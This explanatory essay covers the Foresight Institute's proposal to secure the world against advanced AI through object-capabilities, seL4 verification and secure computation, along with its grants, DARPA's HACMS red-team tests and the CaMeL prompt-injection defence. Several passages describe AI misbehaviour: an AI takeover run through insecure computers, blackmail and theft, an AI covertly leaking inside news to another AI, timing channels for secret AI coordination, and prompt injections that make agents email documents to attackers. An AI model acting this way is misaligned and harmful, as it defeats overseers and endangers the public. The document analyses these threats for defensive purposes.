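# Computer security, cryptography and object-capabilities as a route to AI safety

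## What do Miller and Duettmann propose, and what has Foresight funded?

In *Gaming the Future*, Mark S. Miller, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson propose using well-built computer systems to protect people from advanced AI, even if nobody solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. They want software in which a program can use only what someone has given it access to. They also want a multipolar world, in which many AIs, people and institutions check one another and none dominates. Under these conditions, a misaligned AI would have to bargain for what it wants.

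Miller and Duettmann's proposals rely mainly on three kinds of technology. Object-capabilities are unforgeable references that both name a resource and give their holder the right to use it and pass it on, so a person can give a program only the access it needs for a job. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification, and is meant to rule out the flaws an attacker would look for. Secure computation lets parties compute on data or models without revealing them to one another or to the machine's operator, so that people who do not trust each other can still work together.

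In 2007 Miller, a computer scientist, joined the committee that sets the JavaScript standard, hoping to steer the language towards object-capabilities. Peterson co-founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area, in 1986 and coined the term "open source software" in 1998. Duettmann is Foresight's president and chief executive and started its AI safety grants, so the argument and the funding come from the same small group of people.

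### From a conference paper to a book

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann first made the case together in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a 2017 paper for the First Colloquium on Catastrophic and Existential Risk. Most of it deals with computer security and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean an AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks. A smaller part concerns biotechnology and nanotechnology. They offered several options rather than a single plan, but they distrusted centralised solutions throughout and treated computer security as a prerequisite for every other safeguard. They wrote that most of the necessary techniques had existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but that adoption was difficult because a software economy worth trillions of dollars already stood on weaker foundations. Their most urgent recommendation, which had little to do with AI, was to put the software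 of the American electricity grid on object-capability foundations.

*Gaming the Future* grew out of this and first appeared as a book on the newsletter platform Substack. In October 2024, Duettmann posted a much simplified version in seven chapters on the forum LessWrong, saying it gave context for Foresight's AI grants (Duettmann 2024).

### The argument in four premises

The book does not number its premises, and it discusses ethics, history and game theory on the way to them. Put in order, its case for security is as follows.

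1. A plausible AI takeover runs through insecure computers.
2. Digital boundaries can be nearly perfect, so a defence need not depend on how intelligent the attacker is.
3. If AIs can get what they want only through voluntary exchange, their goals need not match ours.
4. Human values differ, and a race towards one dominant AI invites a first strike, so power should stay spread out.

**Takeover through insecure computers.** Miller and Duettmann take this scenario from the philosopher Toby Ord. An AI gets onto the internet and hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly protected machines, so deleting the original no longer stops it. It takes over millions more machines for their computing power. Then it empties the bank accounts it can reach from them and recruits human helpers with the money, or with blackmail and propaganda. By this point, Ord says, it is as powerful as a rich criminal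 underworld and much harder to get rid of. *Welcome New Players*, the Foresight Institute book's chapter on AI, includes the rest of the scenario, which Ord calls more speculative. The AI might run billions of cooperating copies, use the stolen computing power to raise its own intelligence, or invent new weapons. It might also influence the leaders of major powers through threats and promises, or have people under its control use weapons of mass destruction.

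The authors are struck by how ordinary the early steps are, since criminals of normal human intelligence can already carry them out. The limited attention of the experts who find flaws and write code to exploit them has helped hold back a coordinated attack on everything at once, but the authors think automation has removed that limit. They point to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which a winning program found and exploited unknown flaws on its own. They conclude that a world safe from AI must first be safe from cyberwar.

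Peterson and colleagues argued that locking up the first AGI would not change this, because knowledge of how to build one would spread and somebody would build another and release it. The only limits on it would then be the rules that other computer systems enforce, and those rules are only as sound as the machines they run on.

Miller and Duettmann think software can have boundaries that intelligence cannot break, whereas enough force can get through any physical wall. A processor can keep one program out of another's memory, and encryption can keep a message from anyone without the key. These protections take very little computation, and an attacker cannot get through them by applying more force. Software is still full of holes because programs have to cooperate, which means opening channels through the boundaries, and mainstream systems open them far too wide.

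Peterson and colleagues concluded that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, "that security is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". If so, people could build defences before AGI exists that would still hold afterwards. Their favourite example is seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system kernel based on object-capabilities. They acknowledged that nobody can be certain that a given system is perfect, and that a proof about software assumes the chip it runs on matches the model in the proof. They could not rule out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a confined AI might talk its keepers into releasing it, but they found it implausible.

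Miller and Duettmann propose relying on voluntary exchange instead of shared goals, which would spare people from having to solve alignment first. They call a change "Pareto-preferred" if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and they reason that parties who are free to refuse will tend to agree only to changes of roughly that kind. They agree with the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that almost any advanced AI will want to keep existing and gather resources, whatever else it wants. They think these drives are harmless where an AI can satisfy them only by making deals, but dangerous once it can act on others without their consent.

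Their model for such a world is civilisation, which they describe as a superintelligence that already exists. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a thought experiment from earlier work by Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, in which someone passes problems and rewards through a window in a sealed box. A box of algae and fish would solve very few problems, a person would solve more, and an industrial civilisation vastly more. Companies and states already outdo any individual by this measure and pursue their own aims, yet people mostly manage to live among them through contracts, prices and law. The proposal is for AIs to join on the same terms.

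Security is only one part of the machinery here. The authors list six ways in which anyone who asks another party to do something can keep the result close to what they wanted:

- choose the right agent;
- inspect how it works inside;
- limit which actions it may take;
- explain the request well;
- reward cooperation;
- monitor the effects.

Computer security limits what an agent can do, but an agent can still profit from misbehaving within those limits. Miller and Duettmann therefore want to combine security with incentives and monitoring.

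Exchange also requires people to have something to offer. In 2017 the authors expected AGI to leave human skills with little or no economic value, and they turned to Drexler's Inheritance Day proposal. Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources of space, most of it held in trust at first. In the book's AI chapter they put more weight on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and trading for the rest.

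Even if engineers could build one supremely powerful AI and give it any goal they liked, they would still have to choose the goal, and philosophers have never agreed on what is good. Peterson and colleagues doubted that anyone would settle the matter before the technology arrived. They compared the search for the right goal to the old question of who should rule. Political thinkers improved on that question by asking whether there had to be a single ruler at all.

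Pursuing a dominant AI could provoke a war before anyone builds one. If a nuclear-armed country believes that a rival will soon control an AI able to take over the world, it has a reason to attack first. According to Foresight's chapter on AI, this belief creates the incentive to strike even if such an AI is impossible. Peterson and colleagues argue to alignment researchers that anyone able to shape the first AGI so thoroughly that it serves human interests should also be able to stop it from seizing power, and could use that ability to put many such systems in many hands, serving different ends.

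### The comparison with the US Constitution

The authors use the American Constitution as an example of successfully divided power, partly, they admit, because they know it best. They compare the position of its framers to that of AI designers now. The framers had to set up an institution far more powerful than any citizen, made up of officials whose aims the citizens would often not share. The 2017 paper opens with James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary", and the authors read Madison as afraid of the alignment problem.

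On this reading, the framers gave each office only the power its job required, rather than trying to find officials with the right goals. They also set the offices against one another, so that officials in one would resist the ambitions of those in another. The resulting government was slow and full of friction, and the authors consider the friction a benefit. They call the approach "depessimizing" because the framers aimed to avoid tyranny rather than to create the ideal government. The authors think the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years, through an industrial revolution its framers could not have foreseen.

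The principle of least authority is the computing equivalent of giving an office limited powers. Under it, a program gets only the authority its current task needs, where authority means everything the program can cause to happen, directly or through other programs. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 corresponds to the constitution. It enforces a few fixed rules under which specialised programs make requests of one another, and it contains no expert knowledge.

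Miller and Duettmann concede that the framers of the US Constitution had an easier job in one respect, because they could draw on long experience of human nature and politics, whereas AIs may cheat in unfamiliar ways. Foresight's chapter describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues in which an AI giving investment advice had bad inside news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. It was allowed to talk about the weather, and it mentioned clouds on the horizon. Human readers noticed nothing unusual, but a second AI inferred the bad news and based its advice on it. Checks and balances among AIs would have to deal with this kind of hidden communication, and Miller and Duettmann say society may have to work out how over time. They ask only that power stay divided until later, more intelligent minds can improve the arrangement.

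### Foresight's grants

In August 2023 the Foresight Institute opened AI safety grants in three areas it thought other funders neglected: neurotechnology, computer security with cryptography, and the study of safe interaction among many AIs. It expected to give between $1 million and $1.2 million a year. The first ten projects received $440,000 in total, and Foresight lacked the money to fund twelve more that it considered worthy. *Foresight AI Safety Grant Computer Security Prize Launch* describes the Norm Hardy Prize, which Foresight launched at about the same time and which awards $10,000 a year for work that makes the secure way to use a computer the easy way.

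Foresight's grants matched the book most closely in January 2025. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed a budget of $4.5–5.5 million a year and added a fourth area, the automation of research and forecasting. Under security, Foresight asked for working implementations of least authority, systems inspired by seL4, hardened hardware, automated searches for software flaws, and cryptography that helps parties coordinate. It would not fund general alignment research, explaining that many funders already concentrated on aligning AI systems and that it wanted to strengthen human abilities and secure how people and AIs cooperate.

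For the round that closed on 30 June 2025, Foresight kept the budget at about $5 million and gave more space to AI tools that find flaws or help with formal verification. The fuller security call, Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals*, covers provably secure architectures, secure computation, and isolated machines that can prove to outsiders what software they are running. It no longer mentions least authority or seL4, though a proposal on either would fit. Foresight warned in a notice on the same call that the programme's focus was shifting and that it would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round. The programme's overview page, Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, carried that notice for all four areas.

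Foresight shifted towards physical hubs, announcing two "Nodes", in Berlin and the Bay Area, that would offer office space and computing power as well as money. Its list of seven areas began with "AI for Security" and "Private AI" and also included longevity biotechnology and molecular nanotechnology. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, by 2026 the programme was awarding around $3 million a year, usually in grants of $10,000 to $100,000, and Foresight strongly preferred applicants who would work at a hub in person.

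The next call for the Nodes, which closed on 31 October 2026, no longer had a heading for security. It had three headings: local compute, coordination and accountability, and AI-first science. Typical grants run from $30,000 to $100,000, and Foresight allows about three months for review, so decisions should come around the end of January 2027. Some of the older interests remain under the new headings. Foresight Institute's *Local Compute* argues for owning hardware partly on security grounds, since researchers who rent computing power risk exposing their data. Foresight Institute's *Coordination and accountability* asks for AI agents that monitor and cross-check one another, proof techniques that scale, and checks and balances that no single party controls, which is close to the language of the book. However, a team that wanted to build an object-capability operating system would have to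 argue that its project fits a heading meant for something else.

All of these sums cover the whole programme, including brain research and forecasting. Foresight gives no separate figure for security in any of the calls, so the sums don't show how much the security route has received.

The record of who got the money is fuller than the record of what it paid for:

- **Gernot Heiser**, of UNSW Sydney, is one of the people behind seL4. His research group, Trustworthy Systems (2026), announced on 2 March 2026 that he and Rob Sison had won a Foresight grant to connect proofs about software that runs in user mode, outside the kernel.
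- **Florian Tramèr**, of ETH Zurich, probably received his for work on threat models, meaning precise statements of what an attacker can do. Foresight lists institutions and projects separately but apparently in the same order, and ETH Zurich lines up with a plan to write such models for the use of cryptography in AI, and to break existing schemes that lack them.
- **OpenMined** builds tools for secure computation. Its grant supported work with the UK AI Safety Institute on infrastructure for safety research across AI companies, research organisations and government.
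- **Miller** himself appears among the grantees under the name of Agoric, a company that also sponsors the Norm Hardy Prize. Foresight's list gives no project or sum.
- **The Decentralized Cooperation Foundation** appears through Kris Kowal, again with no project or sum.

The other security projects that Foresight describes include a test of how well language models can hack, a training course for companies that use them, and a database of AI security incidents. These are useful, but they concern the security of today's AI products. Of the grants with a known purpose, Heiser's comes closest to the foundations proposed in the book.

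## How would these technologies limit what an AI can do?

Windows, macOS and Linux decide whether a program may open a file mainly by checking whose account the program is running under. Each file has an access control list, a list of the accounts that may use it. Any program running under a listed account can open the file, whether it is a word processor, a card game or an AI agent.

*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, uses Solitaire as an example. The program needs to draw in its window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save a game. But it runs with all of its user's authority, so it could also search the user's email and sell what it finds without breaking any of the system's rules. Phones, and to a lesser extent desktop computers, now put some limits on individual apps. But a program started from the command line, as coding agents often are, still usually gets nearly all of its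 user's authority.

Endo Familiar, a prototype for running AI agents under object-capability rules, starts its agent with access to only one document. The user later gives the agent access to one directory, and then to a read-only version of that directory.

Much of the difference between the two designs comes from how people tell a program which files to use. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. With "cp", the user types two file names and the program opens the files itself. Since the user might have typed any name, cp needs access to every file the user has. With "cat", the user can have the command shell open both files and pass them to the program. Cat then needs no other access, although current systems still give it the user's full access. Passing open files makes the principle of least authority practical, because the user grants access to a file by choosing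 it.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes a subtler failure, which he met in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. (Foresight's security prize bears his name.) It went like this:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
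2. Staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language. They had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX, and gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.
3. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found that the compiler had its licence and agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

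The customer had no permission to access BILL, but the compiler did. The compiler was using authority from both the customer and the company, and its programmers had no way to specify which it should use for a given file.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to SYSX, but some people had a legitimate reason to put output there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to state whose authority it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and things other than files also needed protecting. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

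Under object-capability rules, the company gives the compiler a reference to the statistics file, and the customer gives it a reference to wherever the debugging output should go. The compiler writes each kind of output through the matching reference and never handles a file name. The customer cannot make the compiler write to the billing file, because the customer has no reference to that file to give it.

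*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, proposes that AI agents request access for each task. An agent connected to email, files, a database and a command line otherwise holds the authority of all four at once, so an instruction hidden in an email can lead it to run a command. Under the proposal, an agent summarising quarterly reports might get permission to read one folder for five minutes. If a report contains an instruction to delete every file, the agent may try to follow it, but the file server will reject the request.

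The refusal prevents the deletion, but the agent is still confused. A compiler uses each reference where its programmer specified, whereas a language model chooses what to do partly based on the text it is given. If an agent needs both a private document and a way to send email, a prompt injection can still get it to email the document to a stranger. Object-capabilities help here only if someone can divide the work so that no single agent needs both.

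### How a program gets a reference

An AI that cannot forge references has to get them from somewhere. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis, lists four ways a program can come to hold one:

- **Initial conditions:** it already held the reference when the system started.
- **Creation:** it made the thing in question, and at that moment it is the only holder. Miller calls this "parenthood".
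- **Endowment:** whoever created the program gave it, at birth, a reference that the creator already held.
- **Introduction:** another program, which held references to both parties, sent it one in a message.

A program has no fifth way to get a reference as long as the system stops programs from turning numbers into references, reading one another's private memory, or communicating through global variables that any program can change. C++ lets programs turn numbers into references, and ordinary Java allows such global variables, so neither qualifies without restrictions. Miller sums up the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no reference joins two groups of programs, and no outsider holds references to both, the groups can never interact through the system's official channels.

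In Endo Familiar, the agent's first document is an endowment. The agent can do whatever its reference to that document allows, and it can reply to its user. It cannot open a neighboring file, even if the document names that file, because a name is only text. A prompt injection in the document could make the agent write a false summary or, if the reference permits writing, ruin the document.

The user then gives the agent a reference to a directory. If it is an ordinary reference, the agent can read, change and delete everything inside, and can pass the reference to any other program it can contact. It still cannot reach the rest of the disk, provided the directory object offers no route to its parent.

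Suppose the user decides that the agent should only read the files in a directory. An object-capability gives full and permanent access to whatever it points at, so the restriction has to come from a small program between the agent and the directory. This program forwards requests to list and read files and refuses requests to write or delete them.

However, giving the agent the read-only version doesn't restrict it while it still holds the original, so the user must be able to take the original back. Miller's method for this is the "caretaker", which David Redell described in 1974. The user gives the agent a forwarder that passes on every request, instead of the directory itself, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarder off. The user has to set this up before granting access. Revoking access is easier in seL4, because the kernel lets an owner invalidate a reference and any copies derived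 from it.

A carelessly written read-only wrapper may also return an ordinary file reference when the agent asks for a file, which would let the agent write to that file. Miller's remedy is the "membrane", a forwarder that wraps every reference passing through it in either direction, so that one switch disables all those references.

With a sound read-only wrapper in place and the original switched off, the agent can read the whole directory but cannot alter it. It can still misreport what it read, or repeat it to anyone it can message. Switching off the read-only reference later would stop further reading, but the agent would keep anything it had already copied, including any password to an outside service. Miller distinguishes access, which a caretaker can withdraw, from data, which is "irrevocable knowledge" once someone has it.

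### Counting the risk

Miller and Duettmann draw the remaining risk as a grid called an access matrix, with fallible programs down the side and valuable resources along the top. They colour a cell red if its program can access its resource. They assume that attackers will automate their work and eventually exploit every flaw, so the red area represents the total expected damage. The numbers below, for five programs and twenty resources, are only an illustration.

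| Arrangement | Calculation | Risky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every program can reach every resource | 5 × 20 | 100 |
| Each program gets only the 2 resources it needs | 5 × 2 | 10 |
| The same, with one program formally verified | 4 × 2 | 8 |

In this example, least authority clears far more cells than verification, because it removes some from every row while a proof clears only one row. Counting cells is crude, though, because it gives a shopping list the same weight as a payroll database. The ten remaining cells are the ones the programs need for their work, and they may well be the valuable ones. The count also misses the benefit of making the agent's directory read-only, which removes the risk of tampering but leaves all of the directory's cells red.

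Miller's earlier work with Shapiro suggests another reason for caution. It distinguishes permission, which covers only what a program can access directly, from authority, which also includes the effects it can cause indirectly. The grid records only permissions, so it can miss cases like Tymshare's, where a customer destroyed the billing file without having permission to write to it.

The authors' larger claim is that the same reduction can be repeated inside each program. Miller's thesis goes through four levels: the people in an organisation, the applications one person runs, the modules inside an application, and the individual objects inside a module. An email program needs the address book, for instance, but the mathematics library inside it does not. To picture this, the authors take a square, divide it into nine and cut out the middle piece, then do the same to each of the eight squares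 left, and so on. After n rounds the fraction of the original area that remains is

(8/9)ⁿ

which is about 0.70 after three rounds and 0.31 after ten. Repeated forever, it approaches zero.

Miller and Duettmann say that the picture is not to scale and that they have no idea how to quantify the real amounts. The result depends almost entirely on the fraction of risk each level removes. Miller's four levels would leave 62% of the risk if each removed a ninth, but only 0.01% if each removed nine-tenths, as least authority did in the table. Nobody has measured this fraction for a real system. Multiplying also assumes that every level works as intended, and a flaw in the software enforcing one level's boundaries can undo the reductions at all the levels inside it.

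The process stops at old software. People can put an old program in a confined box and give the box access to very little, but inside the box the program still runs by its own rules, and each part of it can use everything the box holds. In Miller's example, a confined copy of Excel can open only the spreadsheet its user picked, but nothing prevents Excel's square-root function from overwriting that spreadsheet.

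Engineers can divide the software around a language model into small pieces, each with its own references, but they have no comparable way to divide the network itself. In practice, they have to treat the model as a single unit, and the references people give it limit the damage it can do.

### What the seL4 proofs cover

All of these boundaries depend on the kernel, the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. An attacker who takes over the kernel can reach every cell in the grid. The Linux kernel has around 20 million lines of code. The seL4 kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 because its designers moved file systems, networking and device drivers into ordinary programs, which made it small enough to verify.

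*The seL4 Microkernel* (Heiser, 2020) explains the kernel's central proof for non-specialists. The proof shows that the kernel's C code can behave only in ways that a formal specification allows. This rules out whole families of attack, such as injecting code into the kernel or making it write past the end of a block of memory. A separate set of tools checks that the compiled program matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

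A perfect implementation of a bad specification would be no help, so Heiser's group also proved that in a correctly configured system the specification has three properties:

- Confidentiality: no program can read or infer data without read access to it.
- Integrity: no program can change data without write access to it.
- Availability: no program can stop another from using resources it is entitled to.

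The proofs cover some versions of the kernel more fully than others. Heiser (2026) notes in *seL4* that they apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and that a newer version with better control over processor time should be verified in 2027. The confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips is now complete, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Award-winning technology backed by ground-breaking research*.

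The seL4 proofs hold only under certain assumptions, which the seL4 Foundation lists in *What the Proofs Assume*. The hardware must work as its model predicts and must not have been tampered with. On Arm chips, about 340 lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of kernel startup code must be correct. Devices that write directly to memory, as many network cards do, must not overwrite the kernel, so their drivers need to be verified too.

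The confidentiality proof also doesn't cover timing. Two programs with no reference between them might still communicate if one varies how long it keeps the processor busy and the other measures the delay. This would be an obvious method for two AIs to try if they wanted to coordinate in secret. Heiser's group is working on the problem.

Heiser calls it a difficult assumption that the specification matches what people expect, because nobody can prove that a formal statement means what people think it means. Proving the three security properties helps, since they are much simpler than the full specification and so easier to get right. Buyers also have to trust the manufacturer, which could build a trapdoor into a chip. Miller and Duettmann concede that every known way to show convincingly that a machine has no trapdoor costs vastly more than building a correct machine.

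If someone ran the Endo agent on seL4, the kernel would keep it out of other programs' memory. But seL4 does not provide files or directories. The file system and the wrapper that makes a directory read-only would be ordinary programs, which the kernel proof does not cover. Heiser's Foresight grant addresses this gap by funding work to connect proofs about programs outside the kernel. People must also configure the system correctly. If the user gives the agent the wrong directory, the kernel will not stop the agent from using it.

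### Computing on hidden data

Object-capabilities protect the owner of a computer from the programs on it. They do little for someone whose data or model is on another person's machine, because whoever controls the machine can replace the kernel. Secure computation is meant to protect the data or model in that case.

Homomorphic encryption lets someone do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without the key. If E(a) and E(b) are the encrypted forms of a and b, anyone can combine them to get E(a + b) or E(a × b), and only the holder of the key can read the answer. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so in principle a computer can run or train one while the network stays encrypted.

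The Foresight Institute chapter on AI describes a suggestion from Andrew Trask, who founded OpenMined, for training a neural network on other people's data without revealing the network or making them hand over the data. Alice has a neural network, and Bob and Carol have data. Alice encrypts the network and sends it to Bob with a public key, which lets him train it on his data without being able to read the network. He sends it back, and Alice decrypts it. She then encrypts it under a different key and sends it to Carol, who does the same.

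Bob's protection is weaker than Alice's because Alice ends up with a readable network trained on his data, and networks can memorise parts of their training data. Alice also has to trust that Bob trained the network on real data rather than on data designed to corrupt it.

Multiparty computation spreads the secret among several participants. Suppose three AI companies want to know their total number of security incidents, but none will disclose its own figure. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and publishes the sum. The three published sums add up to the total, and no company has seen another's figure. Two companies could work out the third's figure by pooling what they know, so methods of this kind always depend on a limit to how many participants collude.

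Trusted hardware is usually much faster, but it requires more trust. The processor sets aside a protected area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, and signs a statement identifying the software running there. An outsider can check the signature before sending any data. The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody with physical access to the machine has extracted the signing key.

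These methods can protect a hospital's records from an AI company, or an AI company's model weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) from whoever runs the servers. They could also help rivals check one another. The Foresight chapter draws on legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets to describe how companies could agree on common standards, test their models on their own premises and share only the results. Evaluators would learn whether a model had passed without seeing how it works. The chapter says this would be prohibitively expensive on a large scale for now.

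None of these methods makes a model behave better. A model that gives dishonest advice will give the same advice when it runs encrypted, and whoever holds the key will decrypt and read it. Passing a private audit shows how a model did on the tests, but it may act differently later when it has real references. Encryption can also make supervision harder, because a server operator who cannot read a model's inputs and outputs cannot notice that it is helping someone plan an attack. Miller and Duettmann list inspection and monitoring among their ways of controlling an agent, so anyone who hides a model from its host has to decide who else will monitor it.

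## How well have these technologies worked so far?

seL4 is the most thoroughly tested part of the proposal. When its developers finished their first proof in 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof itself ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, everything from design to finished proof took about 25 person-years, including the invention of new tools, and the group thought it could do the job again in under 10. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code. Verification found another 144.

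*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the proof of the seL4 kernel at 11 person-years, compared with two for designing and writing the kernel. At the same rate per line, verifying the 20 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 22,000 person-years. The real figure would probably be higher, because Linux's programmers did not write it with a proof in mind, and Fisher and colleagues found that verifying existing code is harder than developing code and proof together.

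### The drone and the helicopter

The best practical test of seL4 came from HACMS, a programme that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. DARPA paid some teams to secure a set of vehicles and another, the red team, to attack them. The red team came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company Assured Information Security.

The red team first spent six weeks on the unmodified vehicles, with full access to documents and source code, and found serious flaws in all of them. It took over a small quadcopter in flight and crashed the operator's computer. It also gained control of Boeing's unmanned helicopter, although Boeing's engineers had been confident, according to DARPA, that it was immune to such attacks.

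In the programme's second phase, the defenders put seL4 on the computer that handles communications and flight plans. They split that computer into two partitions, one for the security-critical code and one for ordinary Linux with camera software, which they assumed to be full of vulnerabilities. This time DARPA gave the red team the source code and full administrator control of the Linux partition. After six weeks the attackers had neither broken in from outside nor escaped from the partition. In one test they attacked from inside the partition during a flight and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying.

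*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a similar test on the helicopter in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the main computer in flight and compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter stayed safe and the pilot never touched the controls. Gernot Heiser (2021) reports that hackers at that year's DEF CON conference also failed to defeat the quadcopter's defences.

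This is good evidence for confinement. The attackers controlled everything inside their box and knew how everything outside it worked, much as a capable AI might. But DARPA had ruled out physical access, hardware attacks and many attacks on communications. Miller and Duettmann write that the red team made no progress towards finding exploitable flaws, which fits the partition test but not the vehicles as a whole. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's own final report, praises the "unprecedented level of security" and then lists what was still wrong:

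- Some specifications did not match what people wanted. An aircraft could leave the area it was supposed to stay in, and a ground vehicle could hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly.
- The vehicles' communications still had flaws, since DARPA had left much of that problem out of the programme.
- People who were not experts in the verification tools sometimes believed they had stronger guarantees than they did.

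These cases show that attackers can get a bad result from a system even when its kernel works perfectly. None of them involves a program escaping from an seL4 partition.

*Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?* (Heiser, 2025) lists satellites, autonomous vehicles, critical infrastructure and secure communication devices for several countries' armed forces among seL4's uses. A commercial electric car began using it in September 2024. Most of these machines do a fixed set of jobs. A laptop or a cloud server, where an AI agent is more likely to run, has to start new programs and connect them in ways its designers did not foresee.

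### Why such systems are still rare

Capability-based operating systems have existed for six decades. *SoK* (2026), a survey presented at USENIX Security, found that researchers still have no systematic way to compare them and don't agree on what their access tokens are for. It also describes open problems in building a pure object-capability system. Anyone adopting the approach therefore has no standard design to follow.

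Slowness is a poor explanation, at least for seL4. Sending a message from one program to another and back takes 986 processor cycles, and the hardware alone accounts for 790 of them. Heiser puts more weight on seL4's lack of file systems, network software and drivers. He had hoped that companies and volunteers would supply these, but they did not produce a secure operating system. Few people outside his group have the expertise to design well on top of seL4, the build tools were arcane, and he admits that his group also contributed poor designs.

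Miller and Duettmann blame incentives and say the software world is not yet "hostile enough". A new company gains more from shipping quickly than from unusual security, and attackers are likely to focus on bigger targets. By the time it is big enough to attract serious attackers, it has the resources to manage its insecurity without fixing it. They expect a major breach to make things worse at first, because frightened organisations will spend more on accepted practices that don't work.

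Miller and Duettmann propose that developers keep running existing programs, but confine them in boxes on secure foundations, and build new, secure programs beside them, so that the old ones gradually matter less. They compare this to the way personal computers grew up alongside mainframes and then displaced most of them. Several tools already support confining old programs. seL4 can run all of Linux inside a box, and a restricted form of JavaScript that Miller helped to develop runs much existing code under object-capability rules.

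The Boeing helicopter is the best example of this approach working. Boeing's own engineers did most of the conversion, in stages. They first ran the whole Linux system in a virtual machine on seL4, which brought no security benefit but gave them a starting point. They then split the system into separate virtual machines with narrow channels between them, and rewrote the most critical parts to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine. In flight tests, the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

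*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the limits of this method. It suits systems in which isolating components from each other is enough to guarantee the desired property. It is less useful if the components change while the system runs, or if safety depends on many large components behaving correctly, and both are true of an office computer running many AI agents.

Even a partial conversion could help a lot. Heiser cites a study of critical Linux flaws which found that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of them and reduced another 55% to below critical severity. His group is now building LionsOS, a simple operating system on seL4, to supply the missing parts. Its shared networking code has fewer than 1,000 lines, compared with about a million in Linux. But LionsOS is for devices with a fixed layout, and in April 2025 Heiser said work on a general-purpose successor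 was in its "very early days".

### CaMeL and prompt injection

AI agents have created a new opportunity to use some of these ideas, because developers are building the software around agents from scratch. The hard case for object-capabilities is an agent that needs both private documents and a way to send email, since a prompt injection can make it email the documents to an attacker. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that addresses this problem by splitting the agent in two.

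Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and email him a summary.

1. A "privileged" language model reads the request but never the notes. It writes a short program: fetch the notes, extract the address, write the summary, send the email.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the notes. It has no tools and can only return an address and a summary.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
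4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It might refuse, for example, to send private notes to an address whose owner has no right to read them.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. It can still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address, which the label check is meant to catch. Neither measure stops the notes from causing a false summary.

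Debenedetti and colleagues call CaMeL's labels "capabilities", but the labels are quite different from object-capabilities. An object-capability lets its holder do something, whereas a CaMeL label is only a record that the interpreter checks before allowing an action. The two could work well together, with object-capabilities controlling which tools an agent has and labels controlling what data may flow into them. CaMeL's results are therefore evidence for tracking data and separating tasks, but only indirect evidence for the architecture Miller prefers.

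AgentDojo tests agents on 97 office, banking, chat and travel tasks, with planted prompt injections. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it as a break from two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". He had proposed the split between a privileged and a quarantined model that CaMeL builds on in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge.

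CaMeL checks each action just before the agent takes it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that this makes it hard to enforce a rule about a whole job, such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed". An agent may also do a lot of work before CaMeL refuses an action. Their extension turns the plan into a simple mathematical model and checks every path through it before the agent acts. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of that path and tries to repair the plan. The method can reject safe plans because it treats a loop as if it might run any number of times.

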